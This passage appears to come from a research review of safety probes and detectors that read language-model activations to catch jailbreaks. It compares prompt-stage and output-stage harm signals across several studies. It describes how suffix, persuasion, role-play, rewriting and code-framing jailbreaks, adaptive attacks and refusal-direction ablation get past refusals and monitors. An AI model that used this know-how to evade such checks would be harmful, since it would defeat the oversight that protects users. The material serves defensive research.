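These are averages, and some of the harmful requests that Llama-2 accepted scored as harmless. The data could also have made the grouping look cleaner than it is. The refused harmless questions came from XSTest, as did some of the questions in the harmless average, which may partly explain why they were close to that average. It can't be the whole explanation, because the same questions moved to the other group a few tokens later.

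### Steering and reply inversion

To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction at the last formatting token. They then added one or the other to the models' activations on harmless instructions. On Llama-3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models. The two directions are close to perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1 on Llama-2.

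Since both directions can cause refusal, this test doesn't show whether they have different effects. Zhao and colleagues designed the reply inversion test to find out. They appended a question asking whether the user's prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If a direction makes the model rate the prompt as more harmful, the reply should shift towards "Certainly", but if it only makes refusal more likely, the reply should stay "No".

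In Qwen2, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction led the model to answer "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. Llama-3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different tokens, so the comparison isn't quite fair. They added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the appended question. The refusal direction had almost no effect there, so they added it to every input token, including the question and the formatting. Some of the difference in results may come from this difference in tokens. Adding the refusal direction could, for instance, have directly affected whether the model chose the word "No".

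Even so, the test is decent evidence that Qwen2 and Llama-3 use the harmfulness direction when asked to judge a prompt. It also shows that an edit can make them misjudge harm. It doesn't show that they use the direction when they write a harmful answer, which is a different task.

The harmfulness direction also depends on the type of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate directions for several risk categories on Qwen2. The harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. When they repeated the inversion test on harmful instructions from this category, subtracting the category's own direction made the model answer "No" every time, as did subtracting the direction for adult content. The direction for political campaigning did so in only 32% of cases, and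 the average over all categories in 52%. A detector that uses one averaged direction could therefore miss some harms that a model recognises, which is a problem for premise 3.

### Which jailbreaks leave the signal in place

Zhao and colleagues tested three kinds of jailbreak. Adversarial suffixes are strings, often meaningless to a human reader, that an optimiser selects to make the model comply. Persuasion prompts reword the request as a reasonable-sounding appeal. Templates place the request inside a longer prompt, such as a role-play scenario.

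Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score sometimes stayed high. Persuasion, by contrast, sometimes pushed both scores below zero. In those cases, the model seems to have represented harmful requests as harmless.

Another possible explanation for the persuasion results is that a persuasive rewrite may ask for something milder than the original request, in which case a lower score would be partly correct. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as compliance if it contained no phrase from a list of stock refusals, so some of the jailbreaks they counted as successful may have produced harmless answers.

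They turned the harmfulness score into a detector called Latent Guard. It averages the score at the last token of the instruction over all layers, and flags the instruction if the average is above zero. It needs only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the group averages. The table compares its accuracy with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each cell gives Latent Guard's accuracy in per cent, followed by Llama Guard's.

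| Prompts | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful suffix jailbreaks | 100 / 100 | 91.0 / 99.2 | 100 / 97.8 |
| Successful persuasion jailbreaks | 41.6 / 0 | 65.0 / 6.8 | 75.0 / 17.8 |
| Successful template jailbreaks | 100 / 76.0 | 100 / 50.0 | 53.5 / 91.4 |
| Harmful requests accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 / 45.5 | 59.3 / 37.3 | 54.6 / 59.4 |
| Harmless requests the model refused | 100 / 84.4 | 78.5 / 50.0 | 91.6 / 50.0 |

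Latent Guard only checks whether the score is above zero, so these figures also show how often each jailbreak left the signal in place. Suffixes nearly always did, and templates did on both Llama models, but on Qwen2 almost half of the templates brought the score below zero. Persuasion brought it below zero in 25% to 58% of cases, depending on the model.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the zero threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and they did not set it to achieve a chosen false positive rate. On ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the Llama-2 version caught 72.7% of unsafe inputs but wrongly flagged 64.7% of safe ones. The Qwen2 version caught only 34.0% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagged 19.9% of safe ones. Llama Guard did better than the Qwen2 version on both measures, catching 47.2% of unsafe inputs and wrongly flagging 7.4% of safe ones.

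Latent Guard also performed poorly on a collection of harmful texts from OpenAI, most of which are not clear instructions. The Qwen2 version detected between 20% and 51% of them, depending on the category. This rose to between 83% and 95% after Zhao and colleagues added a small number of examples from the same collection to the harmful group.

This improvement might mean that Qwen2 recognised the harm all along, in a form the original examples didn't cover. But the added examples were all harmful, so the detector may simply have learned to flag texts that resemble this collection. The published figures for this test cover only harmful categories, so they can't rule out the second explanation.

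Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on up to 400 examples of complying with harmful instructions. The model then accepted new harmful instructions, but its harmfulness score on them hardly changed. A model can therefore lose its tendency to refuse but keep the harmfulness signal, at least with this narrow kind of training.

### What follows for premise 2

A model's failure to refuse is not good evidence that it failed to recognise harm. In the clearest example, the suffix jailbreaks obtained compliance while the harmfulness score stayed above zero in at least 91% of cases. This removes one simple objection to premise 2, that a model which understood the harm would have refused.

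But this evidence isn't enough to establish premise 2, which applies to every harmful answer. Even without a jailbreak, about 41% of the harmful requests that Llama-3 accepted and 45% of those that Qwen2 accepted scored as harmless. Some of these requests may have been borderline, and a better detector might have found harm recognition in others, so these cases are compatible with premise 2 but don't support it.

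All of the scores also come from the prompt. A model could recognise harm in the request but no longer recognise it while writing, or recognise it only once its own answer makes it obvious. Testing whether a model recognises harm while writing requires activations from the answer, for each model and kind of attack. Persuasion would be a good place to start, because the harmfulness signal was often missing at the prompt.

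## Why signals of harm at the prompt miss unfamiliar jailbreaks

The argument for output-stage detectors is based on what a model must represent to write harmful text. A prompt-stage detector reads activations before the model has written anything, so the argument gives no reason to expect such a detector to catch unfamiliar jailbreaks. It may still catch many of them, but we can only find out by testing.

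### What a model needs to know before it answers

At the end of a prompt, a model has to predict only the first token of its reply. It doesn't have to work out the rest of the answer yet, because it can attend to the prompt again at every later token. Suppose a user asks for a story about a chemist teaching an apprentice her trade. The chemistry could be vague, or it could be precise enough to follow, and the model may not settle which until it writes the laboratory scene.

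When tokens are sampled at random from the model's probabilities, the same jailbreak can get a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. The activations on the prompt are identical in both runs, so a prompt-stage detector must give both the same score. It may detect that the request is harmful, but it can't predict which run will produce the harmful answer.

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, so even more about the answer is decided after the prompt. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) found that a prompt-stage detector did almost as well on the reasoning version of Qwen3-8B as on the ordinary version. But they concede that it, like any detector that reads only the prompt, would miss a prompt whose harmful purpose becomes clear only after extended reasoning.

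Models often detect harm in a prompt, as the high harmfulness scores on suffix jailbreaks showed. Safety training encourages this because a refusal usually starts with the first token of the reply, which depends on detecting the harm before the reply begins. But when a jailbreak succeeds, this process has failed somewhere, possibly because the model didn't detect the harm.

### Three explanations of a miss

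When a prompt-stage probe misses a jailbreak, the model may not have recognised the harm. The model may also have recognised it, but the probe had learned to detect something else. Or the probe may have scored the jailbreak higher than nearly all harmless prompts, but still below the threshold for flagging it.

A wrong threshold is the easiest of these to test for. Suppose the threshold is 2, the missed jailbreaks score about 1.5, and 99% of harmless prompts score below 1. Lowering the threshold to 1 catches the jailbreaks and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless prompts. If the jailbreaks instead score about 0, like most harmless prompts, no threshold will separate them, and the problem is in the probe or the model.

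To find out whether the probe or the model missed the harm, a researcher can apply the test of premise 3 to the prompt by training a new probe on the missed attack family. If the new probe works, the old one missed a signal that was present. If even a flexible probe fails, the model probably didn't represent the harm.

### Probes that learn the form of a request

The best-known evidence against prompt-stage probes comes from *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a study of seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier, trained on the final layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. Its accuracy was above 98% when one harmful and one harmless collection were split at random into training and test data.

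They then trained probes on the harmless instructions in Alpaca and one harmful collection, either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested the probes on three new collections. HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests, and Dolly contains harmless instructions. The table gives the share of each new collection that the probes flagged on two of the models.

| Model | Harmful training data | HarmBench | AdvBench | Dolly (false alarms) |
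|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 0.4% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the probe flagged harmless instructions about ten times as often as harmful requests. These are plain requests rather than jailbreaks, so the study doesn't directly test unfamiliar types of jailbreak. But a probe that misses an unfamiliar plain request is unlikely to do better when someone disguises it.

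Wang and colleagues report accuracy at one threshold, so these figures can't show whether a different threshold would have worked better. In the last row, nearly all the harmful requests might have scored just below the threshold and above the remaining 94.6% of Dolly. The AUROC would then be about 0.95, and a slightly lower threshold would fix the problem. Or they might have scored below almost everything in Dolly, which would make the AUROC close to 0.

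Their other tests show more about what the probes learned. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each request with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original requests flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions, depending on the model and data. GPT-4o then paraphrased these versions to change their form. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe correctly passed 20.6% of the harmless versions of AdvBench requests before paraphrasing and 96.0% after.

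The probes therefore depended heavily on the form of a request. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases reached 84% to 100% accuracy on the random splits, so the collections were easy to tell apart by wording alone.

Paraphrasing the original harmful requests as well would have been useful. A probe that relies only on form should miss the paraphrased requests, while one that also detects harm should still catch some. Without this test, we know that form was enough to trigger the probes, but not whether they also responded to harm.

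When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly, the models correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench. They conclude that the models understand harm and the probes fail to use this understanding. That is plausible, although the models may have judged harm only because they were asked. They also call learning superficial patterns inherent to probing, because it persisted with other classifiers and at other layers. But the training data in those tests still lacked harmless requests written in the same form as the harmful ones, so the probes couldn't learn to ignore that form.

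More varied data reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Fomin tested four models and found that AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points on held-out collections. Reweighting the examples, balancing the classes and removing the directions that identify a collection did not close the gap.

### Predicting which jailbreaks will succeed

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict from the last token of a prompt whether the model would comply. The prompts were all harmful, consisting of 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. The researchers ran them on five open models and used an automatic grader to decide which succeeded.

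When training and test data included the same jailbreak methods, probe accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirch and colleagues then took the ten most successful methods and held out one at a time from training. The mean accuracy of linear probes was 41% on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Gemma-7B, 62% on Llama-3.1-8B, 64% on Llama-3.2-3B and 79% on Ministral-8B. These averages seem to include one probe tested on familiar methods, so accuracy on unfamiliar methods alone is probably slightly lower. Two kinds of more flexible probe were not consistently better.

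Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt. That could be right, but accuracy at a fixed threshold is again hard to interpret. Each held-out test contains 300 attempts. The most successful method on Llama-3.2-3B worked 14% of the time, or 42 times in 300, so failures probably far outnumbered successes in these tests. A probe that predicted success every time would then be 14% accurate on that method, even if it gave its highest scores to the 42 attempts that worked.

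Even if the threshold was appropriate, the study provides little evidence about whether models recognise harm. Two attacks could use different ways to stop a model from refusing, while the model recognised the harm both times. A probe trained to predict whether an attack succeeds would fail to transfer between them, but a probe for harm might still work. Kirch and colleagues also acknowledge that features common to all attacks may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

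### A signal that builds across layers

Mohammad and Bayazıt report much better results. They read the last token of the prompt at every layer and compute a separate harmfulness direction for each. Their method resembles the difference of means, but gives less weight to directions in which prompts with the same label vary a lot. The score at layer l is

p(l) = cosine of the angle between h(l) and v(l)

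where h(l) is the activation and v(l) is the harmfulness direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, harmful prompts score near zero until about layer 8 and then rise steadily to 0.4 or more in the late layers. Harmless prompts fluctuate around zero.

Their detector, HERALD, reduces these scores to seven numbers and passes them to a very small neural network. One of the seven is the fraction of layer-to-layer steps where the score rises. If the scores at five successive layers are 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the score rises at three of the four steps, so the fraction is 0.75. On Llama-3.1-8B, this fraction averages 0.83 for jailbreaks and 0.49 for harmless prompts.

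HERALD was trained on WildGuardMix and tested on eight benchmarks, including a collection of jailbreaks called WildJailbreak. Performance was measured by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and has a maximum of 100. On WildJailbreak, HERALD scored 95.8 with Llama-3.1-8B and 98.4 with OLMo2-7B.

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak draw on the same source, so Mohammad and Bayazıt also built a harder test from 412 WildJailbreak prompts that shared little wording with the training data and used attack strategies absent from it, such as fictional framing. The scores fell only to 93.1 and 95.7. Llama Guard 3, the separate text classifier, scored 94.8 on the same prompts.

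This is good evidence that a prompt-stage detector can catch some unfamiliar jailbreaks. Most of the performance comes from the final layer, since its score alone gives 96.3 on the full WildJailbreak test with OLMo2-7B. But the detector might be recognising the style of jailbreaks rather than harm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the score first becomes high at layer 7.4 on average for jailbreaks and at layer 14.2 for plain harmful requests. If jailbreaks hide their purpose and the model detects it only gradually, as Mohammad and Bayazıt suggest, we would expect the signal to appear later for jailbreaks. Early layers mostly hold information about wording and form, so we would expect a detector that responds to style to give an early signal.

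Harmless requests in a jailbreak format would help settle this, but Mohammad and Bayazıt don't report how many of the 412 prompts were of this kind. They also don't separate out the results for successful jailbreaks, which matter most to a developer.

Performance also depends on the training data. HERALD's F1 score on HarmBench with Llama-3.1-8B was 84.9 when it was trained only on the Aegis dataset, compared with 97.6 when it was trained on WildGuardMix. The model and test requests were the same, so a failure of the model to recognise harm can't explain the difference. The cause must be what the detector learned or where its threshold fell, but we can't tell which from an F1 score at one threshold.

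### Asking the model to classify the prompt

If a model doesn't need to assess harm before it answers, a developer can instruct it to. David and Fomin (2026, *Prompted to Discriminate*) append a 29-token instruction to the user's message that tells the model to label the input as malicious or benign. A probe reads the model's activations at the last token of the instruction. The software then discards the instruction, and the model answers as usual. This adds little computation because the model doesn't have to process the message a second time.

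David and Fomin tested this on 13 collections, nine of which contain malicious prompts, and held out one collection at a time. They compared the instruction with several alternatives, including one that asks for a meaningless label, A or B. Each cell in the table shows the AUROC, followed by recall at a 1% false positive rate, both averaged over the nine collections with malicious prompts.

| Model | No added text | "A or B" | "Malicious or benign" |
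|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 / 31% | 0.93 / 22% | 0.94 / 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 / 30% | 0.95 / 34% | 0.95 / 35% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 / 18% | 0.94 / 35% | 0.95 / 42% |

The meaningless labels improved AUROC about as much as the real ones but lowered recall on Llama. With the real labels, the probe's recall on WildJailbreak rose from 18.0% to 42.7% on Llama. It still missed more than half of the prompts, even though its training data still included other jailbreak collections.

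A badly placed threshold probably doesn't explain most of these misses, because David and Fomin set the threshold to flag 1% of the harmless prompts used in the test. They caution that scores from probes trained on different collections aren't perfectly comparable, so the differences between columns are more reliable than the absolute figures.

It's harder to say whether the instruction makes the model recognise harm or only makes existing recognition easier to read. On Gemma, David and Fomin computed a separate direction for each source of malicious prompts. The average cosine between these directions was 0.18 without added text, which is nearly perpendicular, and 0.90 with a classification instruction. When they held out one source and computed a direction from the others, that direction detected the held-out source's malicious prompts with an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and about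 0.93 with it. Premise 3 therefore looks false at the last token of Gemma's prompts, because the signal there takes a different form for each source.

But almost any added text raised the AUROC to about 0.93, even when it didn't ask for a judgment. With no added text, a probe that combined all the prompt's tokens at an earlier layer reached 0.958, higher than the 0.949 that the single-token probe reached with the malicious-or-benign instruction. Much of the information was therefore already in Gemma's activations, but at tokens or layers that the single-token probe didn't read. David and Fomin don't claim that any of their probes detect harm itself.

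David and Fomin's results also help to explain the failures in *False Sense of Security*. With the same Llama model and layer, their probe had an AUROC of 0.983 on AdvBench requests without added text and caught 77.7% of them at a 1% false positive rate. Wang and colleagues' probes caught at most 41.7% and raised more false alarms. The most obvious difference is that David and Fomin trained on many more collections, including other plain harmful requests. The activations therefore held enough information to detect most of AdvBench, and the failures there came from Wang and colleagues' probes or thresholds. The cause is less clear for HarmBench, where David and Fomin's probe caught only 24.2% of requests.

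### Changing the threshold or the training examples

The most direct way to separate the explanations is to change one part of a detector and keep the rest the same. Tehabsim and colleagues did this with thresholds and with reference data, the labelled examples a detector uses to compute its scores.

MTK, one of their detectors, flagged far more harmless prompts from real users than intended. With the same threshold, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2. A higher threshold would bring false alarms down to the intended 5%, but MTK would then miss more attacks. Developers therefore can't fix some misses by adjusting the threshold without causing more false alarms. An attacker can worsen this tradeoff by lowering the scores of harmful prompts. A probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of the adaptively attacked ones.

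To test the effect of reference data, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of MTK's 800 harmful examples with prompts resembling one attack family. They reset the threshold each time and kept the test prompts the same, so the model's activations on them didn't change. Detection of individual families still changed substantially, and better coverage of one could mean worse coverage of another. Neither an outdated threshold nor a difference in what the model recognised can explain this change; the detector was using different features depending on its examples.

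None of these studies shows that a model failed to represent the harm in a particular jailbreak. Showing that would require a flexible probe that fails even after training on the same attack family, and all of the transfer tests here leave the tested family or collection out of training. Even clear evidence that a model failed to represent harm at the prompt would not settle the necessity claim, because the model could still represent it once it starts to write.

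## Signals of harm while the answer is written

A jailbreak can disguise a request, but the answer still has to contain the harmful material in some form. Chua and colleagues compared activations on jailbreak prompts with activations on the answers those prompts elicited, to see whether the harm signal returns with that material. Their results are the best evidence for the necessity claim, although the results for one of the three attacks support it only weakly.

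### Three attacks at two stages

Chua and colleagues mainly studied Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed prompt directions from 300 harmful requests in AdvBench and 300 harmless ones in UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the answers, they needed harmful text that the models would normally refuse to write. They obtained it by removing the refusal direction from the models' activations, as Arditi and colleagues had done. They then averaged the activations over the first 32 tokens of each answer and computed

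answer harmfulness direction = mean of harmful answers − mean of harmless answers

answer refusal direction = mean of refusals − mean of harmful answers

with each direction scaled to length 1.

Along these directions, they measured three kinds of successful jailbreak: DAN (role-play), PAIR (rewriting) and CodeAttack (code framing). The table shows the results at layer 27 of Llama.

| Input | Harm signal at the prompt | Refusal signal at the prompt | Harm signal in the answer |
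|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | High | High | High |
| Role-play (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Negative | High | High |
| Code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless requests | Low | Low | Low |

The rewriting attack is the most informative because its prompts scored as less harmful than ordinary harmless requests, but its answers scored about the same as other harmful answers. A detector using this direction would miss the attack at the prompt but might catch it in the output. Role-play is less informative because its harm signal was already high at the prompt, as it was for most templates in the Latent Guard tests on Llama models.

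Answers to the code attack scored above harmless answers but well below the other harmful ones. If a developer set a threshold using only the role-play and rewriting attacks, these answers could fall below it, so premise 3 may hold only partly here. The paper is inconsistent about this attack. Its layer-by-layer analysis describes the harm signal in the answers as moderate but visible, while its discussion of limitations says the models treat the attack as fully benign at both stages.

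On Qwen, the answers followed the same pattern, but the evidence from the prompts is less clear. The paper reports moderate to high scores on both directions for the rewriting prompts in one place and negative harmfulness scores in another. The clearest case of a model detecting harm in the answer but not in the prompt therefore comes from one attack on one model. All three attacks put the whole request in one prompt, so the pattern may not hold in long conversations, and there is some evidence that it does not.

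### What the answer directions measure

The harmful and harmless answers that Chua and colleagues used differ in more than harm. Their published examples are the opening of a set of bomb-making instructions and a list of books on Roman history. A direction computed from such pairs could respond to dangerous subjects or to step-by-step instructions, rather than to harm itself. Answers to the code attack might then score lower because they look like programs, even if the model recognised the harm equally well. Harmless answers about the same subjects, in the same formats, would help separate these explanations.

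The refusal direction has a better control, because it compares two sets of replies to harmful requests. Chua and colleagues found a strong refusal signal in the answers to role-play and rewriting attacks, and suggest that it appears too late to change what the model does. But some of this signal arises because the harm and refusal directions in the answers overlap. At layer 27, their cosine is 0.27 on Llama and 0.69 on Qwen. If the average harmful answer is 10 units from the average harmless one, it is also 2.7 units further along the refusal direction on Llama, and 6.9 units on Qwen. On Qwen especially, a high score on either direction could reflect harm recognition, an inclination to refuse, or both.

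Models can also represent harm in the prompt and harm in the answer differently. On Qwen, the harmfulness directions for the two stages had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 at layer 12 and 0.31 at layer 27, although they were more closely aligned on Llama. This is a reason to train output-stage detectors on answers rather than reuse a probe trained on prompts. Chua and colleagues also computed the directions for Mistral, Phi and Gemma models, and in all five model families each answer direction was positively aligned with its prompt counterpart.

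### The choice of the peak token

For each category, the plotted answer scores come from the single token position where the signal peaked. Chua and colleagues chose these positions because different attacks express harm at different points in the answer.

Picking the highest of many scores makes a signal look stronger than it is, but this probably doesn't explain the result. Suppose scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, and each category contains 100 answers. The average at each position then has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest of 32 such averages will be about 0.2. The harmless answers are also scored at their peak position, so their score rises by a similar amount.

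A more serious problem is that the right token to read depends on the attack, which isn't known in advance. A detector has to check every token, which increases false alarms, or average over many, which weakens a brief signal. The plot supports the claim that the harm signal becomes strong at some point in the answer, but it doesn't show that the signal lasts, or how many answers a detector would catch at a given false positive rate. The peak might also come from one alarming word that could appear in a harmless answer on the same subject.

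### Training a model to use the signal

Chua and colleagues then tested whether the signal could help prevent harmful answers. Their method, HARC, trains a model so that harmful inputs score high on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, while harmless inputs score high on neither. It can target the prompt, the answer, or both.

The table compares these versions with a model trained only to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as before. Each cell lists results for rewriting, persuasion and code attacks, in that order. The numbers are average harmfulness ratings by GPT-4o, rescaled from 0 to 1, rather than shares of successful attempts.

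| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples only | 0.18 / 0.13 / 0.39 | 0.35 / 0.36 / 0.49 |
| With directions linked at the prompt | 0.08 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.27 |
| With directions linked in the answer | 0.11 / 0.01 / 0.22 | 0.21 / 0.11 / 0.33 |
| With directions linked at both | 0.06 / 0.01 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.04 / 0.34 |

Linking the directions in the answer reduced harmfulness for every attack on both models, so the answer's activations contain something that training can use. But linking them at the prompt worked about as well on Llama and better on Qwen. If the harm signal were much more reliable in answers, we might have expected linking them in the answer to work better. The code attack was still the hardest to prevent. Even after training at both stages, its activations stayed close to those of harmless inputs.

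These comparisons rest mostly on single training runs. Training also changes the activations, so a successful defence doesn't prove that the original model represented the harm internally. Mitra also tested a probe on the opening tokens of answers, but withdrew support for the paper's empirical results in November 2026.

### Models with activations for unwritten words

*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) studied masked diffusion models, which, unlike models that write one token at a time, have activations at positions where they have not yet written a word. A masked diffusion model starts with the prompt followed by a fixed number of blanks, called mask tokens. At each step, it computes activations at every position, predicts words for the blanks and fills some of them in. Attention runs in both directions, so each position can also draw on later ones.

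Hazimeh and colleagues trained two linear classifiers for each of three models. One takes as input the final layer's activations averaged over the prompt, and the other takes their average over the answer's positions before any of these are filled in. The training data contained 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones, but no jailbreaks, which appeared only in the tests.

The table shows attack success rates in per cent with no detector, with the prompt classifier and with the answer-position classifier, in that order. DIJA is an attack for diffusion models. ReNeLLM places the request inside a harmless-looking task. The averages cover nine sets of harmful inputs, one of which contains plain requests.

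| Attack | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| DIJA | 97.1 / 63.4 / 6.3 | 94.3 / 79.4 / 44.0 |
| PAIR | 100 / 1.7 / 30.0 | 96.1 / 3.3 / 46.7 |
| ReNeLLM | 100 / 23.3 / 39.4 | 100 / 88.9 / 100 |
| Average of nine | 63.3 / 11.3 / 11.6 | 44.3 / 20.3 / 32.4 |

On LLaDA-8B, a linear classifier applied to the answer positions detected most of the DIJA attacks that the prompt classifier missed. The blanks' effect on the model's computation doesn't fully explain this difference, because DIJA still succeeded 85.7% of the time when Hazimeh and colleagues classified the prompt's tokens in the same run, with the blanks present. Information about harm was much easier for a linear classifier to find at the answer positions than at the prompt.

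The answer-position classifier was worse on most other attacks. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless questions that sound dangerous from 12.2% to 20.0% on LLaDA-8B, while the prompt classifier left that rate unchanged. A weighted average of the two classifiers' scores did better than either alone, reducing the average attack success rate to 3.3% on LLaDA-8B and 13.2% on Dream-7B.

On the diffusion models, the prompt classifier caught nearly all successful PAIR attacks, while the answer-position classifier missed many. This is the reverse of the result on Llama, where the rewriting attack went undetected at the prompt but was detected in the answer. One possible reason is that the diffusion models had not yet written anything. Activations at blank positions can contain a forecast of the answer, but they can't show the model recognising harm in words it hasn't written.

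The study is therefore only indirect evidence for the necessity claim. It shows that positions in the answer can contain information about harm that is hard to find at the prompt, even for an attack that was not in the training data. DIJA prompts also have an unusual format, so testing harmless requests in the same format would help show whether the classifier detects harm or the format.

### What Google's and Anthropic's probes read

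Google and Anthropic have both developed probes for commercial chatbots, but the probes monitor different stages of an exchange. The Google probes that Kramár and colleagues describe monitor only the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers leave probes on outputs to future work. Google drew on this research when it deployed probes against cyberattack requests.

The performance of these probes can vary widely between unfamiliar attacks. The probe that missed only 2.41% of requests wrapped in published jailbreaks missed 42.46% of requests that another Gemini model had rewritten as stories, and neither kind of attack was in its training data. An automated check confirmed that the rewritten requests still drew harmful answers, so the probe wasn't just missing requests that had become harmless. These results don't test whether harmful output requires a readable internal representation of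 harm.

Anthropic's probe reads the prompt and then every token of the answer, so it is the closest commercial test of the argument. Cunningham and colleagues evaluated a version for Claude Sonnet 4 on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attack success rate was about 1.4%. None of these testers' work had been used to train the classifiers.

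The test exchanges come from people held out of the training data, but they may still contain the same kinds of attack, since two testers could independently try role-play, for example. The target is also narrow, so the probe may do well without recognizing harm. The result shows that an output-stage probe can work at a low false positive rate, but not how well it would work on a new attack family.

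In the production version, the probe reads activations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate text classifier. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Human testers made about 198,000 attempts against it and found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The flag rate and the testers' results are for the whole system, so we can't credit them to the probe alone.

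### The model's judgement or the text

A high probe score on an answer could mean that the model represents the answer as harmful, or only that it represents content the probe has learned to associate with harm.

Comparing a model's activations as it writes an answer with its activations as it reads the answer back can't settle whether harmful output requires a readable internal representation of harm. A model that generates text token by token will compute the same activations again, apart from rounding errors, when given the finished exchange with its original formatting.

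A more informative baseline is a different model of similar ability that reads the same exchanges but did not write them. A researcher would train the same kind of probe on each model's activations, set the thresholds to the same false positive rate, and test both probes on a held-out attack family. If the probes do equally well, the text is enough to explain the result, and we have no reason to think the probe detects a judgement specific to the model that wrote it. If the writer's probe does clearly better, the writer's activations probably contain information that the other model didn't get from reading the text. A text classifier trained on the same data is easier to build, but it differs from the writer's probe in more ways than the other model's probe does.

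Cunningham and colleagues compared their probe with two text classifiers at the same false positive rate. The probe did better than a very small classifier and almost as well as a larger one based on Claude Haiku 4.5, so reading the text was enough to match the probe. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than combining the two text classifiers. However, Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights using the test data, which probably makes all the combinations look better than they are.

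They also found that the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less on how to rank jailbreak attempts than the two text classifiers did, and suggest that the probe uses complementary signals. Those signals need not be Claude's own judgement. The probe is linear and uses a different model's activations, so we would expect it to make different mistakes. It also learned from the labels of a text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4, so its success shows that Claude's activations contain enough information to reproduce much of that classifier's judgement.

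When Kramár and colleagues instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the text of prompts, it missed 20.65% of the requests rewritten as stories, about half as many as the probe. But it missed 8.74% of the published jailbreaks, more than three times as many as the probe. Since the same model could often identify the harm in the stories when asked, the probe's failures on them don't mean that the harm was unreadable.

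If any capable reader can recognise an answer as harmful, the model that wrote it probably can too, but that doesn't show that the model must recognise the harm to write the answer.

### False alarms over a whole answer

The risk of a false alarm grows with the length of an answer. At the independent 0.1% rate per token from the earlier example, the chance that a harmless 500-token answer triggers no alarm is

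0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

so the detector would flag about 39% of harmless answers. To flag only 0.1% of them, its false positive rate per token would have to be about 0.0002%, or one token in 500,000.

A higher threshold makes harmful answers harder to catch. If scores on harmless tokens follow a normal distribution, the threshold has to rise from 3.1 to 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose tokens in a harmful passage score 2 standard deviations higher than harmless ones on average, with the same spread. Each of these tokens then has about a 0.5% chance of reaching the threshold, and the detector would miss a 50-token harmful passage about 80% of the time.

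Pooling, or combining the scores of several tokens, can solve this problem. Averaging 16 independent scores divides the standard deviation by four, so the threshold can fall from 4.6 to 1.15 without more false alarms. The average over 16 harmful tokens is about 2, so it nearly always exceeds the threshold. In practice, scores on neighbouring tokens are correlated, so the benefit is smaller.

Pooling can also hide a short harmful passage. Four harmful tokens in a window of 16 would raise the average by only 0.5 in this example, well below the threshold. Kramár and colleagues found that this problem was severe when they placed harmful requests among very long collections of computer code. The table shows how three of their probes performed. They ran these probes on inputs, but the same trade-off applies to answers.

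| Pooling method | Attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over the whole input | 99.13% | 0.5% |
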